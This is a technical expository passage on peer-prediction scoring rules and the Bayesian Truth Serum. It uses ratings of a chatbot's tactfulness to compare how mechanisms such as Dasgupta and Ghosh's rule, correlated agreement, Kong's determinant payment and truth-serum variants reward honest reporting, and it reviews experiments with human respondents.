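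A rater's judgement must also change what she expects her peer to report. If she expects the same answer from him whether or not she found the reply tactful, the scorer must enter the same forecast for both of her possible reports, and she gets the same score if she lies. Miller and colleagues show that this happens only by coincidence in their model, where different products produce different patterns of judgement.

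A rater may know something about her peer that the scorer doesn't. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who knows some computer science and can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. The scorer's forecast of their reaction ignores this knowledge, so she may score better by reporting whichever answer leads the scorer to a forecast closer to her own. They compare her to the "yes-man" in a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast, an employee who has a hint of what his boss thinks. In that situation, no scoring rule can separate his own opinion from his guess about the boss's. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for every opinion that would help predict the peer's report, for example how good the proposal is as economics and as computer science.

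### When everyone says yes

The figures in the table also depend on the peer being honest. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no rater can gain by changing only her own. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always saying "yes". If all the other raters always say "yes", a rater gets 1 − (0.664 − 1)² = 0.887 for saying "yes" and 0.653 for saying "no", so she should say "yes" whatever she thinks of the reply.

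This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on the replies. Each rater earns 0.887 without reading the replies, compared with 0.768 for reading them and reporting truthfully. Even if all the raters said "no" every time, they would each earn 0.831. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, cite earlier work showing that such mechanisms generally have this weakness, since always saying "good" and always saying "bad" are both equilibria and at least one of them earns raters more than telling the truth.

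Miller and colleagues knew that raters might collude. They suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert when the reports look suspicious. The scorer can also subtract another rater's reward from each rater's own, so that all payments add up to zero. Raters then can't all profit from saying "yes", because their average payment is zero whether they all lie or are all honest. But always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, and it takes less effort than reading.

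A scorer who knows the prior exactly can design payments that remove some of these equilibria. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two options for a scorer who doesn't know the prior. He can ask the raters to predict one another's answers, which is the idea behind the Bayesian Truth Serum, or he can have each rater judge many similar items.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

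Dasgupta and Ghosh use many items because a scorer can't tell from one item whether two raters agree because they both examined it or because they both always say "yes". With more items, the scorer can check whether the raters' reports match more often when they are about the same item than when they are about different items.

Suppose a rater and her peer both judge reply 1. She also judges reply 2, which he doesn't see, and he judges reply 3, which she doesn't see. The scorer gives her one point if their answers on reply 1 match and subtracts one point if her answer on reply 2 matches his answer on reply 3.

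If both are honest, they agree about a good reply with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and about a poor one with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, an average of 0.63. Their answers on two different replies match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The expected reward for honesty is the difference, 0.125.

If both raters always say "yes", they match on the shared reply and also on the different replies, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A rater who tosses a coin also earns 0 on average, even if the coin is weighted to come up "yes" 55% of the time. A rater who reports the opposite of her judgement while her peer is honest earns −0.125 on average.

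The scorer doesn't need to know the prior to calculate any of this. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any rater a higher payoff. This holds even if raters differ in ability and use different strategies on different items. The proof assumes that each item has only two possible answers, that the items look alike before anyone examines them, and that raters who make an effort are right at least half the time. Their model includes a hidden true answer for each item, but the arithmetic above also works if "good" only describes how people tend to respond.

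The incentive is weak when nearly all the items are alike. If 95% of the replies were good, an honest rater would earn only about 0.024, because two honest raters would often give the same rating even to different replies. The scorer could multiply the rewards by five, but luck would then affect each rater's pay more.

### More than two answers

Checking only for identical answers is too narrow a test for star ratings. If one rater gives a reply four stars and another gives it five, this still suggests that both read it. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended the method to more than two possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. Their mechanism, correlated agreement, gives credit for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than by chance.

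For each pair of judgements *a* and *b*, let

Δ(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) − P(*a*) P(*b*)

where P(*a*, *b*) is the share of items that the rater judges *a* and her peer judges *b*, and the other two terms are how often each of them makes that judgement overall. The scorer gives one point on a shared item if Δ is positive for the pair of reports, and no points otherwise. He then applies the same test to their reports on two different items and subtracts the result. In the yes/no example, Δ is 0.0625 for "yes" with "yes" and for "no" with "no", and negative for the mixed pairs. The expected reward for honesty is the sum of the positive entries, 0.125, as before.

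No strategy has a higher expected reward than honest reporting. The expected reward is the sum of Δ over all pairs of judgements whose reports earn a point. Honest raters earn the point for every pair with a positive Δ and for no pair with a negative one, which gives the largest possible sum. Raters who ignore the items have an expected reward of zero, because the positive and negative values of Δ cancel out.

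Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness: no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty, and uninformed strategies have a strictly lower one. Some lies may still score as well as honesty. Suppose a four or a five from one rater makes both fours and fives more likely from another, and no other rating more likely. A rater can then report every four as a five without lowering their expected score. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the condition that rules this out, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative Δs.

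The scorer has to know which pairs have a positive Δ. If he doesn't, he can estimate the signs from the raters' reports on many items, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

### Paying for information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* gives a general explanation of why these methods work. In the framework, the scorer pays each rater an amount equal to the mutual information between her reports and her peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

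The logarithmic rule gives one way to calculate it. Someone forecasting the peer's answer without seeing the rater's report should say 55%, for an average logarithmic score of −0.688. If she first sees the rater's honest report, she should say 66.4% or 41.1%, depending on the report, and her average score rises to −0.656. The improvement, 0.032, is the mutual information between the two raters' reports.

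By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, nobody can increase the mutual information between two variables by altering one without access to the other. Suppose the rater reports "yes" whenever she judges "yes", but tosses a coin to choose her report whenever she judges "no". This scrambling lowers the mutual information between her report and an honest peer's from 0.032 to 0.011. No other way of scrambling her judgement can raise it above 0.032.

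The inequality holds whatever the peer does, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy: no other strategy ever earns a rater more. The method of Miller and colleagues guarantees that honesty is best only if the peer is honest. A rater still has no positive incentive to be honest if the peer ignores the replies, because the peer's answers then contain no information about the replies and every report earns zero.

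*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* also shows that the data-processing inequality holds for a family of information measures. One of them adds up the gaps between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur if the answers were independent. When there are only two possible answers, this measure yields Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

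The drawback is that the scorer has to estimate mutual information from the reports, and the guarantee assumes a very large number of questions. With only a few questions, chance patterns look like information. If two raters judge four replies by tossing coins, their answers will often appear related.

### A payment that needs only four items

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduces a measure that avoids this problem. For yes/no questions, the scorer splits the items into two halves. In each half, he counts the items where both raters said "yes" (*a*), only the first did (*b*), only the second did (*c*), and neither did (*d*). He then calculates the determinant *ad* − *bc* for each half and pays the product of the two.

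With two replies in each half, the determinant is 1 if both raters approved of the same reply and rejected the other, −1 if they made opposite choices, and 0 if either rater gave the same answer twice. For honest raters, the determinant averages 0.125 in each half, so the average payment is 0.125², or about 0.016. Raters who always say "yes" get zero.

Misreporting multiplies the average determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For the rater who tosses a coin after each "no", that number is one half for both determinants, so on average she earns a quarter of the honest payment. Kong multiplies the determinants from two separate halves of the tasks because she wants to reward raters whose judgements are reliably opposite as well as those whose judgements are similar, and the product of two negative determinants is positive.

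The mechanism is dominantly truthful, and no set of strategies earns raters more than they would get if everyone were honest. It requires at least twice as many items as there are possible answers, or four for yes/no questions and ten for one-to-five-star ratings. The scorer needs no prior, and the raters don't have to share one. But each rater must use the same strategy for every item, and raters must not communicate. Kong suggests giving each rater the items in a separate random order, so that raters have no obvious way to vary their strategies together.

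The payment is very noisy, however. With four replies, two honest raters get nothing about 93% of the time, 1 about 4% of the time, and −1 nearly 3% of the time. A guarantee about the average therefore does little for a rater who judges only a few replies, and she may not be able to tell from her payments that honesty is worthwhile.

### Swapped labels

Suppose all the raters read the replies carefully, but say "no" when they judge "yes" and vice versa. Their reports are as informative as honest ones, so they receive the full 0.125 under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, and the full payment under Kong's mechanism and the mutual-information rule. Under the original method, they earn 0.763, just below the 0.768 they would earn by reporting honestly.

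Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that a scorer who doesn't know the prior generally can't pay people less for all swapping labels than for all reporting honestly. If a population that approves of 55% of replies swaps its labels, its reports look exactly like those of an honest population that approves of 45%, so the scorer has to pay both the same.

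They consider such equilibria unnatural and risky, because all the raters would have to agree on the swap. Their argument is plausible for words like "yes" and "no", which already have a meaning, but less so for a scale whose labels are easy to misread, such as one on which 1 might be the best mark or the worst.

The mechanisms with dominant truthfulness are weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule in one respect. A lone rater who swaps the labels while her peers report honestly loses nothing under Kong's payment, because both determinants change sign, but would average −0.125 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that full effort and honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that an item has a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more than half the time.

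### A cheaper cue to agree on

Raters can also agree on something other than the quality they were asked about. Kong describes a problem raised by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in which participants collude to base their answers on the first letter of the question without reading the rest. Their answers vary from item to item, unlike when everyone always says "yes", so subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the reward.

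Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If all the raters say "yes" to long replies and "no" to short ones, their answers match on every shared reply and on half of the pairs of different replies. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, they each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times the reward for honest judgement. The table gives the average reward under each method when every rater follows the same strategy.

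| Strategy of all raters | Original method | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Mutual information | Kong, four replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | 0.768 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Always yes | 0.887 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped labels | 0.763 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Yes if the reply is long | 0.859 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |

The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out that raters can score higher by reporting length instead of tact, because it only compares a judgement with scrambled versions of that judgement. A rater notices length separately, so it isn't a scrambled version of her opinion about tact, and her peer notices it too. The methods reward whatever raters perceive in common, and people agree more reliably about length than about tact.

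A rater who follows length while everyone else is honest earns nothing on average, because length doesn't predict their answers. But once the others follow length, an honest judgement of tact earns nothing. Raters might also start following length without coordinating if it is slightly related to tact, because busy raters would then earn something by using it, and would earn more as others did the same.

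Checking some replies against an honest expert may not be enough to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose that everyone else judges replies by length, and that the scorer replaces the peer's answers with the expert's on a random share of the replies. Even if the expert always recognises a good reply, judging honestly earns 0.25 on checked replies and nothing on unchecked ones, while judging by length earns nothing on checked replies and 0.5 on unchecked ones. Honesty therefore earns more only if the expert checks over two-thirds of the replies. Adding peer prediction makes the expert's checks less effective in this case, because checking even a small share could be enough if the scorer rewarded only the checked replies.

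Kong mentions another approach, which assumes that more sophisticated raters know what less sophisticated raters believe. A careful reader can then predict how a careless one will answer, but not vice versa. This may be reasonable if everyone can see the length of a reply, but it is an additional assumption about the raters that the scorer may not be able to check.

### More shades of opinion than permitted answers

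So far, raters have both judged and reported only "yes" or "no", but most impressions come in degrees. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied raters whose impressions can fall anywhere on a continuous scale but who must report "high" or "low". The scorer announces a threshold and asks them to report "high" for any impression above it.

In their main example, each rater's impression of an essay is the sum of its quality and a personal error, both drawn from a standard bell curve with average zero. Suppose the scorer rewards agreement and asks raters to report "high" when their impression is above 0.1, which is slightly above average. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but she thinks there is only a 48% chance that her peer's impression is also above 0.1, so she does better by saying "low". Once raters like her have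 switched, "low" becomes more common, which gives raters with slightly higher impressions a reason to switch too, and this continues until everyone says "low" about every essay.

The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh stops this slide, but the scorer still can't choose the threshold. Suppose a teacher wants graders to say "high" for only the top 16% of essays. A grader whose impression is exactly at the threshold believes her peer has a 28% chance of saying "high". This is well above the 16% expected by chance, so she gains by saying "high", and so do graders with slightly lower impressions. The threshold falls until graders call half of all essays "high".

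Frongillo and colleagues show that this halfway point is the only stable informative threshold in the bell-curve example. The same is true for Kong's mechanism and for a small-group version of the Bayesian Truth Serum. When the distribution of quality is lopsided, the stable threshold moves, but it still depends on the distribution rather than on the teacher's instructions.

This matters for a question such as "Is this reply tactful?", because the scorer may have a demanding standard in mind. If raters follow the rewards, "yes" will come to mean something like "more tactful than usual for this batch". Adding replies from a ruder chatbot would then change which of the original replies get a "yes", even if nobody's impression of them had changed.

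Asking raters for more detail can reduce the problem. Frongillo and colleagues propose having raters report "low", "medium" or "high" under correlated agreement. The scorer then decides which of the two final answers "medium" counts as. In the bell-curve model, this gives the scorer several stable thresholds to choose from. Miller and colleagues had already shown that when products come in only two types, a scorer who knows the prior can make honest reports of broad categories an equilibrium. However, the category boundaries in their construction depend on the raters' beliefs.

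### Human play and the quality of individual raters

The guarantees assume that people work out, or learn, which strategy pays best. Kong and Schoenebeck cite 2014 laboratory research by Gao and colleagues as evidence that people don't always tell the truth under peer prediction, and suggest that multiple equilibria may be part of the reason. Miller and colleagues foresaw that an honest rater would sometimes lose money by chance and might blame her honesty.

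A scorer may also want to use the rewards to find out which raters are good. Kong proves that her expected payments rank raters by how much their reports reveal about the true answer, even though the scorer never sees it. The proof assumes that there are at least three informative raters and that their reports are independent of each other given the true answer. If there is no true answer, the ranking shows at most how closely each rater follows whatever the raters have in common, and a careful rater with unusual standards may come last.

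Ranking individuals also takes a lot of data. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater scores −1, 0 or 1 on each shared reply. An honest rater averages 0.125, but she needs to rate roughly 120 replies before her average is two standard errors above zero, the expected score of someone who tosses a coin. A more perceptive rater, who approves of 90% of good replies and 20% of poor ones, would average 0.175. To distinguish the two raters with the same confidence, the scorer would need each of them to rate about 1,500 replies. The scorer can reduce this number by scoring each report against several peers and averaging the results, as Miller and colleagues suggest for raters who dislike risk, but must then pay for more ratings of every reply.

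## The Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks raters to predict other answers

The method of Miller and colleagues requires the scorer to know how raters expect one another to answer. Drazen Prelec removed that requirement with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method he designed for subjective questions and published in *Science* in 2004. Each rater answers two questions: "Is this reply tactful?" and "What percentage of raters will say yes?" The scorer rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted.

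### The two parts of the score

The score for the answer itself is the information score:

information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / typical predicted share)

Suppose 60% of a large panel say "yes", and the typical prediction is 50% for each answer. Everyone who said "yes" scores ln(0.6/0.5), or about +0.18, and everyone who said "no" scores ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22.

The typical prediction is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions, which the scorer finds by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a share. If even one rater predicts 0% for an answer, the geometric mean for that answer is zero and its information score is infinite or undefined. The scorer should therefore not allow predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

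The prediction score uses the logarithmic rule. For each answer, the scorer multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds the results. The total is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and any other scores less. If 60% say "yes", a rater who predicted 50% gets −0.02 and one who predicted 90% gets −0.31. In a large panel, a rater's own answer hardly changes the shares, so she does best by predicting the shares she expects.

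The full score is the information score plus a positive weight α times the prediction score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the method to train a language model, notes that the scores sum to zero when α is 1. If everyone on the panel predicted 50%, the six raters who answered "yes" each gain 0.16 and the four who answered "no" each lose 0.24, so the gains and losses cancel.

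### Why an honest answer should be surprisingly common

A rater who finds a reply tactful has reason to think others will too. She also knows that people who find it tactless will expect fewer "yes" answers than she does. The average prediction should therefore be lower than her own, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the panel predicts. A rater who finds the reply tactless can reason the same way about "no".

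This holds even for a rater who knows she is in the minority, and who would be encouraged to hide her opinion if raters were paid for agreement. She might think that only 10% of people share her opinion, but if she expects everyone else to predict 5%, her answer still has the best chance of being surprisingly common.

The previous example, in which half of the replies are good, shows the size of the incentive. Raters judge 80% of good replies and 30% of poor ones tactful. A rater who finds a reply tactful predicts that 66.4% of answers will be "yes", and one who finds it tactless predicts 41.1%. The table gives the expected information scores when the panel is very large and everyone else is honest.

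| Her judgement | Reports yes | Reports no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.08 | −0.37 |
| No | −0.29 | 0.12 |

Prelec's proof shows why honest answers score best in general. Suppose the reply is good. The actual share of "yes" answers, 80%, is about 1.21 times the 66.4% predicted by one peer who said "yes". A forecaster who sees only that peer's answer should put the chance that the reply is good at 73%. If she also sees our rater's "yes", she should raise it to 88%, which is an increase by the same factor.

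The two ratios are equal by Bayes' rule. The information score is therefore the average improvement in the logarithmic score of a forecast of the rating distribution when the forecast uses the rater's answer as well as a peer's. An honest answer leads to the forecast that the rater herself would make, and the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so no other answer has a higher expected score. The scorer doesn't have to make these forecasts, because the raters' predictions provide the information he needs.

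Honest raters earn an average information score of 0.10 in this example. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that nearly everyone will, they earn about zero. With α at 1 the average total score is zero either way, but with α at 0.5 honest raters average 0.05. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* restates Prelec's result that, in an infinite population, no other equilibrium gives raters a higher total score than honesty does. Some give the same total, such as the one in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no".

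### The premises on a question of taste

The argument assumes a large number of raters. With three raters, each rater's own answer is a third of the answers counted. If a rater finds the reply tactful, she expects a total score of −0.04 for saying so and +0.03 for saying "no", because her "no" makes that answer more common than anyone predicted. With ten raters, the honest answer again has the higher expected score in this example, but other examples may need more raters. The scorer can reduce the effect by comparing each rater only with people who answered before her.

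Raters must also share a common prior. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) doubt that people have a belief about others' opinions that their own opinions haven't influenced. Such a belief seems especially unlikely for tact, since people have their own sense of it long before they read a particular reply. Lehmann points out that a rater's answer and prediction together imply her prior, so researchers could check whether priors match. He found no study that reported this check, and public datasets suggest that people's priors often differ widely.

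The Bayesian Truth Serum requires judgements to be independent once we know what share of the population would give each answer, so that knowing one rater's answer doesn't help us predict another's. This holds even for questions of taste if the scorer draws raters at random from a large population and they don't confer. Recruiting groups of friends would violate the assumption.

For questions of taste, the method's least plausible assumption is that raters who give the same answer have the same beliefs about how others will answer. Two raters may both say "yes, the reply is tactful", but if one is sure and the other nearly said "no", the second will probably expect more people to disagree. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that predictions vary considerably among people who give the same answer.

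Small differences of this kind needn't ruin the incentive, as long as holding an opinion raises a person's estimate of how common it is. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" expected more students to be willing than those who were unwilling did. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because your opinion is a sample of one from the population.

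The opposite can happen with taste. Suppose a rater knows that she enjoys bluntness far more than most people. When she finds a reply pleasantly frank, she may conclude that others will find it rude. Her opinion then lowers her estimate of how many others share it, and the information score may reward her for reporting the opposite opinion.

### Variants and what they give up

In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published Robust BTS, which works with as few as three raters. The scorer takes a second rater's prediction, raises it by some amount if the first rater says "yes", and lowers it by the same amount if she says "no". The scorer then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted prediction against a third rater's answer.

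For example, the first rater finds the reply tactful, while the second finds it tactless and predicts 41% "yes". If the first rater knew his opinion too, she would expect 52%. With an adjustment of 20 points, her "yes" raises his 41% to 61%, which is closer to 52% than the 21% that "no" would give. She gets a separate score for her own prediction. The original version of Robust BTS allows only two answers, though Lehmann reports that Radanovic and Faltings extended it to more in 2013. Robust BTS also loses a protection against collusion, since raters can earn more in some dishonest equilibria than by being honest.

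*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) replaces the prediction question with a published distribution of earlier reports, which the scorer provides. A rater earns a reward only if her report matches a peer's, and the reward is inversely proportional to that answer's published share. If 80% of earlier reports were "yes", a match on "yes" earns 1.25 and a match on "no" earns 5.

Suppose a rater who dislikes the reply now expects 36% of people to say "no". Her expected score is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 for saying "no" and 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8 for saying "yes". Faltings and his co-authors say they know of no setting where it is reasonable to assume that people with the same opinion have the same beliefs, and they don't require it. They require only that holding an opinion raises a rater's estimate of that answer's share by a larger factor than it raises any other answer's.

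But the published distribution must be close to what raters believed beforehand. If they had expected only half of people to find this reply tactful, a rater who likes it might now expect 60%. She would earn 0.75 on average for saying "yes" and 2 for saying "no". Past reports are more useful for a restaurant that thousands of people visit than for a chatbot's reply that nobody has rated before.

Choice matching, which Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues published in 2019, keeps the predictions but doesn't score the answers directly. Each rater earns a mixture of her own prediction score and the average prediction score of everyone who gave the same answer. A rater who finds the reply tactful thinks 66% is the best prediction, so she says "yes" to be grouped with the people who predicted it. If she joined the people who predicted 41%, she would expect their average logarithmic score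 to be 0.13 lower. The method doesn't need a common prior or an infinite crowd, but it does need people with different opinions to make different predictions.

Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian markets (2017) replace the predictions with trades. Raters who say "yes" may buy an asset worth the final share of "yes" answers, and raters who say "no" may sell it, at a price the scorer picks at random. Trades go ahead only at prices that both sides accept. In the example, people who find the reply tactful value the asset at 0.664, and the others value it at 0.411. At a price of 0.50, both sides expect to profit by answering truthfully, and a rater who lies expects a loss. The method works only for questions with two answers, and raters earn nothing when the price falls outside the range between the two valuations.

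### Experiments with invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested the original method by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so claiming to recognise one was a lie or a mistake. In their second experiment, 117 students rated 60 items online. Some earned a flat fee per item. Others earned 1.5 times their information score in dollars and saw the payment after each item. Within each group, some also earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

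| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 58% | 24% |
| Flat fee and 25 cents per claim | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and 25 cents per claim | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bribe. Three invented items still fooled many people. One was the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, which 43% of the truth-serum group without a bribe claimed to know. They probably believed it was real, so paying them to be honest couldn't correct their answers.

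The researchers also asked 114 people to vote on whether each participant should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but people were paid according to the truth serum. The truth serum had a smaller effect in an earlier experiment with similar votes, by Barrage and Lee. Lehmann reports that support there averaged 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with the truth serum, which did no better than warning people about the bias in hypothetical votes.

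Prelec and two colleagues used the method to ask American academic psychologists about their own research practices. They e-mailed 5,964 psychologists and received 2,155 responses. The survey was anonymous, so instead of paying respondents, they gave money to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told one group that the size of the donation depended on how truthful their answers were, and told the other group only that there would be a donation.

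Admissions of stopping data collection early, after finding the desired result, rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start rose from 27% to 35%. Only these two of the ten differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be chance. The increases tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentive reduced lying, but the researchers had no independent record of what anyone had done.

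### The scores or the announcement

The psychologists read that an algorithm published in *Science* would reward truthful answers, but they didn't see the formula. Most of Weaver and Prelec's participants read something similar. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because the announcement could work even if nobody calculated a score. He concludes that the announcement makes people's reports more accurate, but that most studies of the truth serum have tested little besides its effect.

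Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tried to separate the two. About 3,000 people rolled a die five times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. A control group heard nothing about honesty. A second group read that an algorithm would measure how truthful they were and that the top third would receive a bonus. A third group read the same text and also saw the current score for each possible answer.

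The researchers measured how far the reported rolls were from those of a fair die, using a statistic that is near zero for honest reports. The statistic was 387 in the control group, 148 with the announcement alone and 101 with both the announcement and visible scores. The announcement clearly helped. The two truth-serum groups did not differ significantly on this measure, but they did when the researchers compared the totals of each person's five rolls. In a simpler experiment with coins, where heads paid an extra cent, the announcement alone raised reports of tails from 43% to 47%.

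Coin flips and dice rolls are a strange test of this method because your own result gives you no information about other people's. If everyone reports fair coin flips honestly and expects others to do the same, heads and tails are both about as common as predicted, so both have an information score of about zero. The formula then gives raters no reason to prefer the truth, so the improvement probably came from the announcement.

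Weaver and Prelec's third experiment is better evidence for the scores. They told 27 people nothing about honesty or how the payments worked, but showed them their earnings after each item. These participants claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, compared with 24% in the earlier flat-fee group and 13% in the group told about the truth serum. Their false claims became less frequent as the survey went on. In the last quarter they claimed fewer invented items than either of the other groups, although only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant.

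So people can learn from the payments that honest answers earn more. But the researchers based those payments on the earlier group, whose members had been encouraged to be honest, and they didn't ask for predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that a crowd left to itself would become honest.

Their first experiment suggests that the truth serum might not reward honesty when many people exaggerate. One group earned 10 cents for each item it claimed to recognise and heard nothing about the truth serum, but the researchers calculated its scores afterwards. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored an average of +0.23, compared with +0.08 for denying it. So many people exaggerated that false claims became surprisingly common, and the formula would have rewarded them.

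This also makes it questionable to announce that honesty maximises a person's expected reward. That is true only if the premises hold and the other raters are honest, which the scorer can't guarantee. Lehmann worries that people who discover this will stop trusting researchers' instructions. He cites a 2019 study in which honest respondents did not earn the most.

The evidence is even weaker for ordinary opinions, which people usually have little reason to hide. Lehmann describes a 2022 experiment by Baillon and colleagues that asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. The truth serum and its announcement produced the same answers as a flat fee. The only difference was that people in the truth-serum group were slightly less likely to leave an answer unchanged when it was already selected on the form.

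### The surprisingly popular answer

Scorers can also use predictions to look for the correct answer to a factual question. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more common than the crowd predicted, even if most people reject it. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because that is a large, famous city.

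Suppose that 65% of people answer "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "no". Those who say "yes" predict that about 80% of people will agree with them. The 35% who say "no" know how tempting the wrong answer is, so they predict 71% "yes". The average prediction is about 77% "yes", well above the actual 65%. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, because more people chose it than predicted.

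The argument assumes two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90% of people would say so, and if it isn't, 65% do. People aren't sure which world they are in, so they predict a share between 65% and 90%. The actual share is 65%, which is lower than predicted and suggests that Philadelphia is not the capital.

The rule can fail if the people who know the answer don't realise how many others are wrong. If those who said "no" had predicted only 30% "yes", the average prediction would have been 62.5%, and the rule would have chosen Philadelphia.

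Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, whether skin lesions were malignant, and the prices of artworks. It produced 21.3% fewer errors than taking the majority answer. All of these questions had correct answers, including those about art, which asked about the works' prices rather than their quality. MIT's project page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists applications to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, but also to artistic judgements.

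A question such as "Is this reply tactful?" may have no correct answer for the rule to identify. If 60% of the panel say "yes" and the typical prediction was 50%, "yes" is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that people underestimated how many others would find the reply tactful. The 40% who said "no" are not mistaken about the reply, yet their answers still score −0.22. Using information scores to pick out good raters would therefore penalise them for an honest opinion.

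## Raters who differ in standards, beliefs and values

Of the ten invented raters who judged the chatbot's reply to the job applicant, four called it tactless. They might have stricter standards than the other six, or they might have misread the reply. They might have expected gentler replies from a chatbot, or care more about kindness than about useful criticism. Any of these reasons can lead to the same answer, but the scorer should respond to each differently.

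### Standards, skill, expectations and values

Two raters can agree about which replies are more tactful and still give different ratings, because they use different cutoffs. If both rank 100 replies in the same order, but one says "yes" to the top 70 and the other to the top 30, they disagree about 40 replies. A scorer who wants to know which replies are better can remove this difference by asking raters to compare replies in pairs. He shouldn't remove it if he wants to know whether a reply is tactful enough to send, because that depends on where people set the cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues studied cutoffs that drift as raters respond to the rewards, but they assumed that all raters use the same cutoff.

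Differences in skill matter only where a rater can be wrong. If the reply tells the user that she may apply again after six months, some raters will check this claim and others will guess. The scorer can verify a sample of such claims and give less weight to the raters who get them wrong. Raters who give more precise answers are not always more skilled. Han and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone who can give a precise probability, and they note that a bad expert, such as a doctor, may be less accurate than a good non-expert, such as a mother.

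Unskilled raters sometimes make the same mistakes. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still say "Florida" if she expects to earn more by matching other people. In another of the paper's examples, graders can judge an essay by its quality, its writing or its length. Those who judge quality approve of 70% of the good essays and 30% of the bad ones, so two of them agree 58% of the time. Two graders who look only at the writing agree 82% of the time, and two who look only at the length always agree.

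Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy relies on careful raters being able to predict what careless ones would say. A grader reports her own mark and can also report the mark a hasty grader would give, and she earns more for information that is harder to obtain. The method doesn't work for differences in taste. Ana likes the reply to the job applicant and Ben doesn't, but neither knows more than the other, and each may be able to predict the other's answer.

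Raters may also have different expectations before they read anything. The rater who thought that 90% of replies were good gained by lying, because the scorer assumed 50%. Her judgement was sound, and the scorer only needed to know what she had expected. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the need for shared expectations a significant obstacle to using peer prediction. In their method, each rater forecasts a peer's answer before and after examining the item, and the scorer infers her judgement from whether her forecast rises or falls. This rater would start at 75% and move to 78% if she found the reply tactful, or to 66% if she found it tactless.

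The scorer has to reach raters before they see the item, which is often impractical. The scorer can avoid this problem if each rater judges many similar items. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* allows raters to have different expectations about the same item, provided that no rater can tell the items apart before examining them.

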